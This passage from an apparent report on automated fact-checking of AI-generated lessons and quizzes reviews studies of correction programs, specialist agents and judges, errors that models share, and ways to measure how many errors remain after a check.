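*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Its program checks each claim in an answer against search results. It then gives a language model the false and unverified claims, along with the evidence against the false ones, and asks for a new version. It keeps the new version only if a larger share of the claims has support than before.

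People checked the program's corrections in 30 tasks, which had an average of 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones each. The program corrected 67.4 percent of the false claims but failed to preserve 27.7 percent of the true ones. In the average task, it corrected about 1.6 claims and lost about 1.2, though the rewrite may have omitted a lost claim rather than made it false. At the same rates, in a lesson with 95 true claims and 5 false ones, the program would correct about 3 false claims and lose about 26 true ones. The actual loss should be smaller if the program flags fewer passages in a mostly correct lesson.

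Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave FactCorrector 100 true claims that it should have left alone, each with both supporting and conflicting passages. According to a language-model judge, 60 to 87 percent of the claims kept their meaning, depending on which model did the rewriting. When answers to history questions were already about 89 percent accurate or better, four rival methods lowered accuracy in 12 of 16 combinations of method and model. FactCorrector held accuracy steady or improved it slightly, but the tool that scored the answers also guided its corrections.

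Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the problem that the good generator had in the example of the 1,000 claims:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *D*

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on the share of answers that were right to begin with, the share of wrong answers it repairs and the share of right answers it damages. Llama 3.1 70B first answered 89.3 percent of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Revision repaired 35 percent of its wrong answers and damaged only 5.4 percent of its right ones, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points. At those repair and damage rates, revision raises accuracy only if initial accuracy is below about 87 percent.

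Across 29 open models, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. The models had no outside evidence, so a checker that can consult a textbook should reduce accuracy less.

Quiz questions are harder to rewrite without introducing new flaws, because the question, options and answer key depend on each other. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model to fix specific writing flaws in multiple-choice questions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but 56 to 68 percent of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. Most of these flaws concern clarity or format rather than facts, and language models judged whether they were present.

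Some of the flaws do make a question factually wrong. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular AI benchmark, language models wrote extra distractors. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with a distractor that was correct rose from 10 to 22 percent. One question was about the change in an element's atomic number. Its answer was "zero", but a new distractor was "does not change", so a student who chose the distractor would lose the mark for a correct answer.

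A repaired question can also contain only true sentences but no longer test what it was meant to test. Moore and Diana describe a 2025 pilot by Firoozi and colleagues, in which GPT-4o revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Experts rated 17 of the revised questions flawless, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

Repeated editing makes the damage worse. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make an edit and then reverse it, so that a perfect model would restore the original document. After 20 steps, the three best models of spring 2026 had corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average, through sparse but severe errors. These edits were harder than correcting a date. One involved splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again. Still, the result is a reason not to send a whole lesson through seven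 rounds of rewriting.

The simplest way to protect the rest of the passage is to let the model write only the replacement for the flagged words. An ordinary program can then insert it and confirm that nothing else has changed. The checker should test the new sentence from scratch and keep the old one. Moore and Diana recommend that people also judge revisions without knowing which version is which, and look for new defects as well as the old one.

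### A corrected lesson and an uncorrected quiz

A fact in a lesson often reappears in the quiz, the slides and the answer sheet. If a checker changes 12 years to 29 in the lesson alone, a pupil who learns the correct figure will lose a mark on the quiz. Before the correction, the pupil would have got the mark because both documents had the same error.

Searching for the number 12 would not find every affected statement. The earlier claim that a season on Saturn lasts about three years also depends on the wrong orbital period, and the correct figure is about seven. The quiz already includes 29 as a distractor, so a program that replaced 12 with 29 would create two identical options.

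Generating the quiz from the lesson does not reliably expose the error. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that models given a routine task left false statements uncorrected 19 to 90 percent of the time, depending on which of the eight models was tested, even when they recognized the statements as false. A model that knows Saturn's orbit takes 29 years may therefore still base a quiz on 12 years if the lesson gives that figure.

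One remedy is to record which passages depend on which facts. *LEDGER* (2026), a document-editing system, uses a graph of these dependencies to find the sections that an edit affects. Its tests include 200 cases in which a change in one place requires changes elsewhere, such as a new figure caption that affects every paragraph referring to the figure. For a course, the graph would link the orbital period to the lesson, the season length, the quiz key and the explanation. If the period were corrected, the checker would review all of them again.

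*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to repair a single question while keeping its parts consistent. The repair prompt gives the model the question, the checker's feedback, the textbook chapter and a worked solution. The model may change the question, the options and the key, but the key must match the solution's final answer. An error in the solution will therefore carry over to the other parts, so the solution has to be checked against the textbook before the model uses it.

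## Specialist agents and a judge

To check the Saturn quiz, a program has to look up the orbital period, calculate the length of a season, confirm that exactly one option is correct, and compare the answer key with the explanation. A model given all these tasks in a single prompt may do each one only superficially. Many designers therefore divide the work among specialist agents, which are often the same language model with different instructions and sometimes different tools.

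In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems*, Ikram, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.2 to adapt school mathematics problems to pupils' interests. Four validator agents check whether each new problem is solvable, realistic, readable and authentic (roughly, relatable for the age group). In one example, the generator turned a question about a 7-inch slice of pizza into one about the centre circle of a basketball court, but kept the 7 inches. The arithmetic still worked, but a validator flagged the circle as unrealistically small. Another agent changed the radius to 7 feet. The actual radius on an American court is 6 feet, but the validator had no source to check against and accepted the new number as plausible.

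Specialists can also be unreliable at their own jobs. Ikram and colleagues' validators agreed with the majority of three human judges on 80 percent of problems for readability, 67 percent for realism and 51 percent for authenticity. Each criterion was tested on 45 problems. The judges hardly agreed with one another about authenticity, so that task may have been too vague for any agent. Ikram and colleagues did not test one agent doing all four jobs, so we can't tell how much dividing the work helped.

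Adding specialists also increases false alarms, as splitting a claim into more parts does, because each agent may wrongly object to a correct passage. Designers therefore often add a judge, an agent that rereads the findings and discards the ones that look wrong.

The best detectors of 2026 would raise 211 flags on the earlier set of 1,000 claims, and only 39 of those flags would be real errors. If a judge discarded 80 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the real errors, the teacher would get about 69 flags, of which 35 would be real, and precision would rise from 18 to about 51 percent. The teacher would no longer see four real errors that the specialists had found. A judge that only filters findings can't raise the catch rate, because it doesn't look for errors that the specialists missed.

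### The AI Textbook Auditor

Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, in *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, presented a system of this kind at a workshop in June 2026. The AI Textbook Auditor looks for errors in published textbooks, but the same steps would work on AI-written lessons:

1. The program divides the book into chapters and cuts long chapters into pieces of 9,000 characters. Neighbouring pieces overlap by 700 characters, to avoid cutting code examples short.
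2. A factual agent extracts claims and checks them. For subjects such as history it searches the web for evidence on each claim, and for technical subjects it relies on what the model learned in training.
3. A technical agent reads the same pieces for errors in code, definitions and reasoning.
4. A judge agent goes through the findings in batches and accepts or rejects each one, with a brief justification.
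5. A human reviewer sees the accepted findings in a table, each with an explanation and a suggested correction, and ticks the valid ones.

A subject expert can write the technical agent's prompt, which lists the types of error to look for and what not to report. The list for computing has eight types, including invalid syntax, examples whose output contradicts the text, and wrong definitions, such as describing a stack as "first in, first out" when it is last in, first out. The expert also has to know the subject's conventions. "The first array element is T[1]" is wrong for C++, where array indexes start at 0, but can be correct in Pascal. An agent without this information will flag correct sentences throughout a Pascal chapter. Cristescu and colleagues say that a badly specified list is the main source of false alarms.

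The prompt also tells the agent to return an empty list if it finds no clear error, because a model asked to find errors may otherwise invent some. The judge's criteria are based on false alarms the team had already seen. Many arose when software garbled accented Romanian letters and an agent mistook the result for an error in the book.

### Fifty-six findings in a computing textbook

The team ran the technical agent on a 283-page Romanian computing textbook for upper-secondary schools, and an expert labelled all 56 findings. Cristescu and colleagues report the totals and the results for two categories, and the row for other findings follows by subtraction:

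| Type of finding | Findings | Correct | Debatable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| All others | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 56 | 35 | 13 | 8 |

The overall precision of 62.5 percent depends heavily on the syntax errors. Without them it falls to 45 percent (17 of 38), and with so few findings the true figure could plausibly be from 30 to 60 percent. The lower figure is probably a better guide to subjects like history or biology, whose lessons contain no program code. Precision would be higher if the debatable findings counted as useful, since only 8 of the 38 were plainly wrong.

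Some of the errors would have misled pupils. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, but the book defined it as a number whose prime divisors have the same sum and product. The book's definition appears to work for 6 if 1 counts as a prime, because 1 × 2 × 3 is also 6. It fails for the next perfect number, 28, where 1 + 2 + 7 is 10 and 1 × 2 × 7 is 14.

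Another error was in a program for converting numbers between bases. It was supposed to reject any base below 2 or above 10, but it tested whether the base was below 2 *and* above 10, which is impossible. Pupils who copied the program would find that the C++ version accepted any base and the Pascal version never stopped asking for input.

The agent had no source collection and found these errors by comparing the textbook with the model's own knowledge, so the 62.5 percent doesn't measure retrieval-based checking. The model's knowledge was probably enough for perfect numbers, because many texts define them correctly. It may not be enough for a detail of local history or a rule that the curriculum changed last year. The run also used a generic prompt instead of the expert's list of computing errors, so it doesn't show how much the list helps.

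The version with web search is closer to a retrieval-based checker. On a 131-page history and social sciences textbook, it produced 72 findings, of which 49 concerned grammar and only five concerned factual errors. One of the five was that the textbook misspelled the names of the Nobel laureates Banting and Macleod as "Bauting" and "Meheod". No expert labelled the findings, so their precision is unknown. An agent that retrieves passages from curriculum standards is only planned.

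Cristescu and colleagues also did not measure recall, so the number of errors the system missed in the textbook is unknown. They did not run the system without the judge either. They point out that the judge can discard real errors and that the reviewer never sees the findings it rejects. Keeping the rejected findings in a separate list would take little effort, and an expert could label a sample of them to estimate how many real errors the judge removes.

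A simple confidence cut-off would probably not replace the judge. The model's correct findings had an average confidence of 0.62 and its wrong ones 0.43, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them well.

### What a judge removes

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured recall for a similar design. One GPT-5 agent looked for objective errors in published AI papers, and a second removed false alarms. The researchers confirmed 263 of 316 findings, a precision of 83 percent. They then planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the system found 60 percent of them. It found 67 percent of the errors in mathematics but only 56 percent of those in ordinary text, which is closer to what a lesson contains.

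The reported precision may be somewhat too high, because the sample included only papers in which the system had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. Bianchi and colleagues did not test the detector without the judge, so we don't know whether the detector overlooked the missing 40 percent of mistakes or the judge rejected some of them.

One measurement isolates the effect of the second stage, though in a very different setting. *AndroidFlux* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the first mistake in records of AI agents operating phones, followed by a verifier that rechecks each candidate. The verifier raised precision from 87.2 to 90.8 percent with almost no change in recall, which means it removed about three in ten false alarms. It compared each candidate with what had appeared on the screen, whereas a judge that only rereads another agent's explanation has less evidence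 to check against.

### One agent or several

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared a single model with three multi-agent designs:

- In the panel, three specialists answer separately and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
- In the debate, three agents read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds, and a final agent combines the results.
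- In the hierarchy, three agents propose answers, three more revise them, and a final agent writes the answer.

They tested each design with four models on three medical tasks, with 200 items per task. They scored the answers and had another model count the false or unsupported claims in the reasoning. Errors in the reasoning matter for teaching too, because a pupil reads the explanation as well as the answer.

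The multi-agent designs scored better than the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons. But the hallucination rate changed by a clearly measurable amount in only 12. It rose in eight of those and fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini. On medical exam questions, that model's rate fell from 15.3 percent of claims when it worked alone to 13.1 percent with the panel. The rate for the small model Llama 3.2 3B rose from 29.7 percent alone to 35.1 percent with the debate.

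Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made almost no difference. But when GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama as the model that wrote the final answer in the hierarchy, the share of claims that contradicted the medical references fell from 14.8 to 4.4 percent. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2 percent, so adding the six Llama agents underneath it did not lower the rate.

This is evidence that extra agents add little, but it covers only part of what a textbook checker does. None of the systems could search for sources. All the agents in a system worked on the same question and, except in the replacement test, used the same model. A rule like the panel's would work poorly for specialists with different jobs, because it would discard an error that only the chemistry agent could notice.

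*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a real division of labour, again outside teaching. The system checks optimization models, which translate a planning problem (such as scheduling deliveries at the lowest cost) into mathematics and program code. Separate agents check the goal, the variables, the constraints and the code. A conductor decides which agents to call, and a program with fixed rules merges and ranks their findings. The single-agent baseline used the same AI model and list of error types, but had to do the whole check in one call.

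| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct models with no false finding (484 cases) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Exact type of a planted error ranked first (1,266 cases) | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 score for errors that language models made (6,292 cases) | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The system's largest gain was in reducing false alarms, which is encouraging for anyone who wants teachers to use a checker. In further tests without the detailed instructions written for each specialist, the system ranked the exact error type first in only 22.8 percent of cases, fewer than the single agent did. Without the final ranking rules, the average number of findings on correct models rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Calling all four specialists every time did not improve the overall scores on real errors. Dividing the work among specialists therefore seems to help mainly when each agent has good instructions and something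 filters the results, though the filter need not be a language model.

The comparison also favors OptArgus because it made about six model calls per case in a test of resource use on the correct models, while the baseline made one. Jang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single model gained much of the benefit of a debate when it could make the same number of attempts. A fairer baseline for a school would be one agent that reads the lesson several times with a different checklist each time, which is close to what specialists do.

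### Mistakes that models share

Using one model as the generator, two specialists and the judge does not give it new knowledge, so all four agents may accept the same wrong orbital period. A different model may also have learned that mistake from similar texts.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together:

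both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. They apply it to two models judging the same false claims, but it works for a generator and a checker as well. Suppose that a generator gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, the checker would be wrong about 10 percent of the claims, and both make the same mistake whenever both are wrong:

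| Correlation | Errors that escape, of 50 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 21 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 | 0% |

The checker is 90 percent accurate in every row, so its accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many of this generator's errors it will catch.

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the yes-or-no answers of 15 open models, after correcting for a tendency to answer yes. On three of their datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On a set of simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, the figure was below 3 percent. Many school facts are that simple, but the errors a good generator leaves in a lesson probably involve more complicated facts.

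Other studies also find that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Well-made distractors presumably make this worse, since they are designed to reflect common misconceptions.

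A model is especially lenient towards its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models judge answers to questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even though the prompt did not reveal which model had written them. Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its earlier answer didn't help much, because it repeated the same error, or a compatible one, in 79 percent of cases.

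Using a different model as the checker is therefore sensible. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped most when the solver and checker came from different families, and least when a model checked itself. The checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Gorbett and colleagues are less optimistic. When they read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another method of reading the activity, shared errors did not fall.

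These results are compatible. Using a checker from a different model family avoids a model's bias in favour of its own work, but all families make many of the same mistakes, and a less accurate checker can cancel the gain. A school should probably choose the most accurate checker it can afford from a company other than the one that made the writing model, and expect a modest improvement.

Adding a whole panel of judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, which is the entailment check that a textbook checker relies on. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

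*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9 percent of the time. Many of the items were ones on which people also disagree, so the error rates would be lower on clear textbook sentences, but the result shows that models can share a misreading even when they have the text in front of them.

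Voting also cannot produce a correct answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. Any system that chooses among their answers must get those 17 wrong too. Even when some models are right, voting may not select their answer. On the Colombian questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but the majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

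Chen's limit applies only to systems whose answer comes from one of the models. A retrieved passage can supply an answer that none of the models contains, which is the best argument for giving the checker a textbook instead of adding more models. Lu and colleagues found that checking improved mathematics and logic more than factual recall, because checking a fact without a source takes the same knowledge as stating it. With the right paragraph, the checker can compare the claim with the text.

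For the same reason, a checker built on the generator's own model can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, notes that such a checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source the generator never consulted, redo a calculation, and follow checks that people wrote after earlier failures. A judge that receives only the specialists' explanations has few of these advantages, so it should also see the retrieved passages.

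A school can look for some shared mistakes without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "Saturn takes longer than Jupiter to orbit the Sun" and "Saturn takes less time than Jupiter to orbit the Sun". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But the test can't detect a misconception that both models hold consistently. If both have learned the 12-year figure, they will accept it and reject its opposite, just as they would if it were correct.

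## Measuring how many errors remain after the check

Errors that a checker misses reach pupils, and counting them requires someone to read the material it approved. Few educational studies have done this. For example, an expert labelled only the passages that the AI Textbook Auditor flagged, which gives its precision but not the share of errors it caught.

In *CODE-GEN*, Duan, Nwanganga and Wang (2026) had people judge the approved material too. The paper's headline percentages make the checker look better than it is, but they are detailed enough for a reader to work out the underlying counts.

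### A question writer and a validator with tools

CODE-GEN writes multiple-choice questions for introductory Python programming courses. An instructor uploads learning objectives, example questions and code. When a user picks a topic, the program retrieves the closest examples and adds them to the prompt for its generator, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then writes a question (usually about a short piece of code), four options, and an explanation of why each option is right or wrong.

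A second model, GPT-5-mini, acts as the validator. It gives a verdict and a reason on each of seven points, including whether the code is valid and whether the option marked as correct is correct. The retrieved examples mainly help the generator. The validator's expertise comes from its tools, a calculator that applies the order of operations correctly and a program that runs Python code in a restricted environment and reports the output, so the validator can check a question about what a loop prints by running the loop.

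This setting suits a checker because running the code settles many of the answers and there is no textbook that could be out of date. Duan and colleagues compared four models before choosing a validator, and GPT-5-mini was the most reliable at finding wrong answer keys and explanations that did not match the options.

The validator does not send questions back for rewriting, so the results cover error detection but not correction. In the conference version of the paper, Duan and colleagues explain that a revision loop requires confidence in the validator, which the study was meant to establish.

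Six people with long experience of teaching introductory programming judged 288 questions. On each of the seven points, they clicked "Agree" or "Disagree" next to the validator's verdict, which gave 2,016 judgements. Duan and colleagues sorted these into four outcomes:

- Success: the validator accepted good content.
- Failure: it accepted bad content.
- Safeguarding: it rejected bad content.
- Inefficiency: it rejected good content.

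### The counts behind the percentages

The paper reports the outcomes as percentages of the 288 questions. One question is about 0.35 percent of the total, so only one whole number fits each published figure. All the counts in this table are calculations from those percentages:

| What the validator judged | Good, accepted | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Good, rejected | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
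| Clarity of the question | 282 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Validity of the code | 275 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 of 9 |
| Fit with the learning objective | 284 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Answer key | 265 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 8 of 12 |
| Explanation of the right answer | 266 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 of 15 |
| Distractors | 230 | 45 | 8 | 5 | 8 of 53 |
| Explanations of the distractors | 248 | 27 | 10 | 3 | 10 of 37 |
| Total | 1,850 | 98 | 35 | 33 | 35 of 133 |

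In the two rows about distractors, the split of the 13 rejected questions into good and bad is an estimate, because the published percentages don't show it. This split best fits the separately published agreement rates between the experts and the validator. It also brings the total number of disagreements to 131, the same as the number of written comments the experts left when they disagreed.

The answer keys matter most to pupils. The generator got 12 of the 288 wrong (4.2 percent), and the validator caught eight of those (67 percent). With only 12 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 35 to 90 percent, so this validator could be poor or very good.

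If a school discarded every question whose key the validator rejected, 269 questions would remain and four of them would have a wrong key, a residual error rate of about 1.5 percent (interval about 0.4 to 3.8 percent). The school would also lose 11 questions with correct keys. This seems worthwhile, because new questions are easy to generate.

The validator did much worse on code. The experts found nine questions with invalid code, and the validator had accepted all nine. It also rejected the code in four other questions, which the experts considered valid. With only nine invalid cases, the true catch rate could still be as high as about a third, since a validator with that rate would miss all nine about 3% of the time.

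Oddly, the validator caught none of these nine faults even though it could run the code. This is possibly because valid code had to demonstrate the concept being taught as well as be free of syntax errors. A program that runs without errors may still be a bad example of a `while` loop, and running it would not reveal that. This explanation is a guess, since the paper does not list the faults.

### Why the success rate looks so high

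Duan and colleagues report a "success rate" of 95.5 percent for code validity, the same criterion on which the validator caught nothing. Both figures are correct. Success means that the question was good and the validator accepted it, so

success rate = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*)

where *f* is the share of questions with a fault and *a* is the share of good questions that the validator wrongly rejects. For answer keys this gives 0.958 × 0.960 = 0.920, the published 92.0 percent. The first factor measures the generator and the second measures false alarms. The catch rate does not appear in the formula at all.

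A validator that approved everything would raise no false alarms, so its success rate on answer keys would be 95.8 percent, higher than the real validator's 92.0 percent. Overall agreement with the experts is hardly more informative, because the real validator agreed with them in 1,885 of the 2,016 judgements (93.5 percent) and one that approved everything would have agreed in 1,883 (93.4 percent).

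The validator is still useful for some of the criteria. Of the 19 keys it rejected, eight (42 percent) were wrong, compared with 4 percent of all the keys. A teacher who can check only 19 questions should check those. Catch rate and precision measure this usefulness, but the paper reports neither.

Duan and colleagues also conclude that the tools made validation substantially more reliable. They did not run the validator without its tools, so their results cannot show how much the calculator and the code runner contributed.

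### The validator's own slips

Some of the validator's false alarms came from mistakes that had nothing to do with Python. In one question, the first option was the value 2, which was correct, and the second was the value 3. The validator correctly worked out the answer as 2, took this to mean option 2, and rejected the answer key. In other cases, it wrote in its analysis that the question was fine but gave a negative final verdict.

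In the first case the validator had already computed the value, so an ordinary program could compare it with the text of the marked option. Another simple program could hold back any verdict that contradicts its own explanation, provided that the validator had to state its conclusion in a fixed form.

A validator that confuses an option's value with its position can also miss errors. Suppose the correct value is 2, listed first, but the key wrongly marks the second option. A validator that computes 2 and looks for "option 2" will approve the wrong key. The paper does not report such a case, but the validator could make this mistake whether the key is right or wrong.

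### Experts who had already seen the verdict

The expert judgements behind all these counts have two weaknesses. The experts saw the validator's verdict and reasoning before giving their own, and each question had only one rater.

An expert who sees "the marked answer is valid" beside a plausible question may click "Agree" without working through the code. The interface also made agreeing easier, because experts had to write a reason when they disagreed. The study counted a wrong answer key as a success if the validator approved it and the expert overlooked the error, and it counted a mistaken rejection as a caught fault if the expert went along with it. Both mistakes make the catch rate look higher.

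*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives some idea of how large such an effect could be. Its model judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos without seeing the judge's scores, then rated them again with the scores in view, some of which the researchers had secretly replaced with wrong ones. In the 26 usable cases, the raters objected to the wrong score 44 percent of the time. They also objected to 10 percent of the correct scores.

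If CODE-GEN's experts noticed the keys the validator missed at the same rate, the four they found would imply that it missed about nine in total. The catch rate would be 8 of 17, or 47 percent, and the residual error rate would be 3.3 percent instead of 1.5 percent. These figures show that the result depends heavily on how carefully the six experts read. They are not better estimates, because judging a pacing score is a very different task from checking a line of Python.

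Raters can also miss an error because they don't know the subject. One of the videos placed DNA replication in prophase I of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but replication happens before the division begins. In the blind round, all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The model judge detected the mistake. Adding more raters would not have helped unless one of them knew some biology, so the people who label errors need to be independent and have either subject knowledge or a reference book.

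Duan and colleagues could not calculate agreement between raters because every expert received different questions. They point out that the six experts agreed with the validator at similar rates, which suggests similar standards. But the rates would also be similar if all six had tended to trust the validator.

### Other counts, and a human baseline

*Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) also reports how many errors remain after a check, in a system that generates practice exercises. A panel of models rejects about 36 percent of the candidate exercises. Eight teachers of Advanced Placement courses rated 446 exercises that had passed. They called 86.5 percent "good", 2.2 percent factually incorrect, and 3.6 percent faulty because they had several valid answers. The rest were confusing or irrelevant.

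The 2.2 percent is about ten exercises, with an interval of roughly 1 to 4 percent. A pupil can also lose a mark unfairly on a question with several valid answers, so the share of exercises that could be marked wrongly is closer to 6 percent. CODE-GEN's 1.5 percent is not directly comparable, because its validator checked only whether the marked option was valid, not whether another option was also valid.

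The teachers rated only exercises that had passed the filter, so these figures do not give its catch rate. A filter that rejected exercises at random would also have left some percentage of errors behind. Two teachers rated the same exercise in only 37 cases, and their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. (Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

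A residual error rate also needs a human baseline, because people write wrong answer keys too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and went back to the original exam whenever at most one model agreed with the official key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none among the 48 in two other exams.

That is 2 of 73, or 2.7 percent, and the method would have missed any wrong key that several models agreed with. On these numbers, checked AI questions may be no worse than some published exams, but the samples are far too small to establish this. The true error rate for the exams could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 9 percent.

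Rankings do not provide an error rate either. *StudentBench* (2026) tests AI tutoring for the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants. Expert tutors compared pairs of AI lesson plans and practice problems, and one ranking reflects the accuracy of examples and answer keys, along with difficulty and fit with the student's mistakes. Anthropic's models did well in it, but the score measures only how often experts would prefer one model's problems to another's, and the preferred problems could still have many wrong keys. *StudentBench* also collected flags from students who disagreed with an AI's answers, but warns that these are not verified errors.

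### Planted errors and their correct twins

Researchers can get around the shortage of errors by planting them. They take material they know is correct, change one fact, and see whether the checker flags the change. Since they know where every error is, they can measure the catch rate without relying on a rater to find the errors.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests models on calculations in medical physics, shows how to do this well. In one of its tests the planted error is a missing correction for distance in a radiotherapy calculation. Each set of numbers produces five tasks:

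1. The model does the calculation itself.
2. It checks a worksheet in which the correction is missing.
3. It checks only a final result that lacks the correction.
4. It checks the correct version of the worksheet.
5. It checks the correct version of the result.

With 20 sets of numbers, this makes 100 tasks. The correct twins in tasks 4 and 5 reveal false alarms. *MedPhysBench* also counts separately how often the model finds the first wrong step, because a model can reject a worksheet for the wrong reason. A checker that rewrites lessons would then change something that was right.

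Task 1 helps to explain the misses. If a model leaves out the correction in its own calculation and also approves worksheets that leave it out, it probably lacks the knowledge, and a textbook might help. If it calculates correctly but approves the faulty worksheet, it probably didn't check carefully, and a better checking procedure might help. To test a lesson on Saturn the same way, evaluators could ask the checker for the planet's orbital period, then give it one version of the lesson with the wrong figure (12 years) and one with the right figure (29 years).

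Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, though. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, GPT-5.4's F1 score was 52 percent on texts with artificial errors and 10.6 percent on errors from published newspaper corrections. The gap is not exact, because the first score is for finding the wrong words and the second is for finding the wrong sentences, but finding a sentence should if anything be easier.

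Another problem is that a checker similar to the generator may share the generator's errors and so miss them. It may well recognize an error that a researcher plants, such as changing 29 years to 12. A sound evaluation therefore needs both planted errors and natural ones that people have found independently of the checker.

Raters should also rate how serious each error is, before they learn what the checker did. A misspelled planet name and a wrong safety instruction in a chemistry lesson each count as one error, but a checker that catches only misspellings is not much use. People also detect large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel*, raters objected to 29 percent of the planted scores that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. An average catch rate can come mostly from blatant errors, so an evaluation should report the rate for each level of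 seriousness.

If the checker rewrites text, the raters need to judge the final version blind as well.

### How many items are enough

Small samples are especially misleading when they contain no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

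| Items checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The check of 15 multiple-choice questions from TeachMateGPT found no invented facts, but the true rate could still be as high as 18 percent. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of items gives approximately this upper limit.

How precisely the catch rate can be estimated depends more on the number of errors than on the number of items. Only 12 of CODE-GEN's 288 questions had a wrong key. With 100 wrong keys and the same catch rate of 67 percent, the interval would narrow to about 57 to 76 percent. Getting 100 wrong keys would take about 2,400 questions at GPT-4.1's error rate, and 20,000 at an error rate of 0.5 percent.

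People could label every question that the checker rejected and a random sample of those it accepted. If they read one accepted question in five, each missed error they find represents about five. The estimate of missed errors is less precise this way, but sampling takes far less work than reading everything and is far better than reading only the rejected questions.

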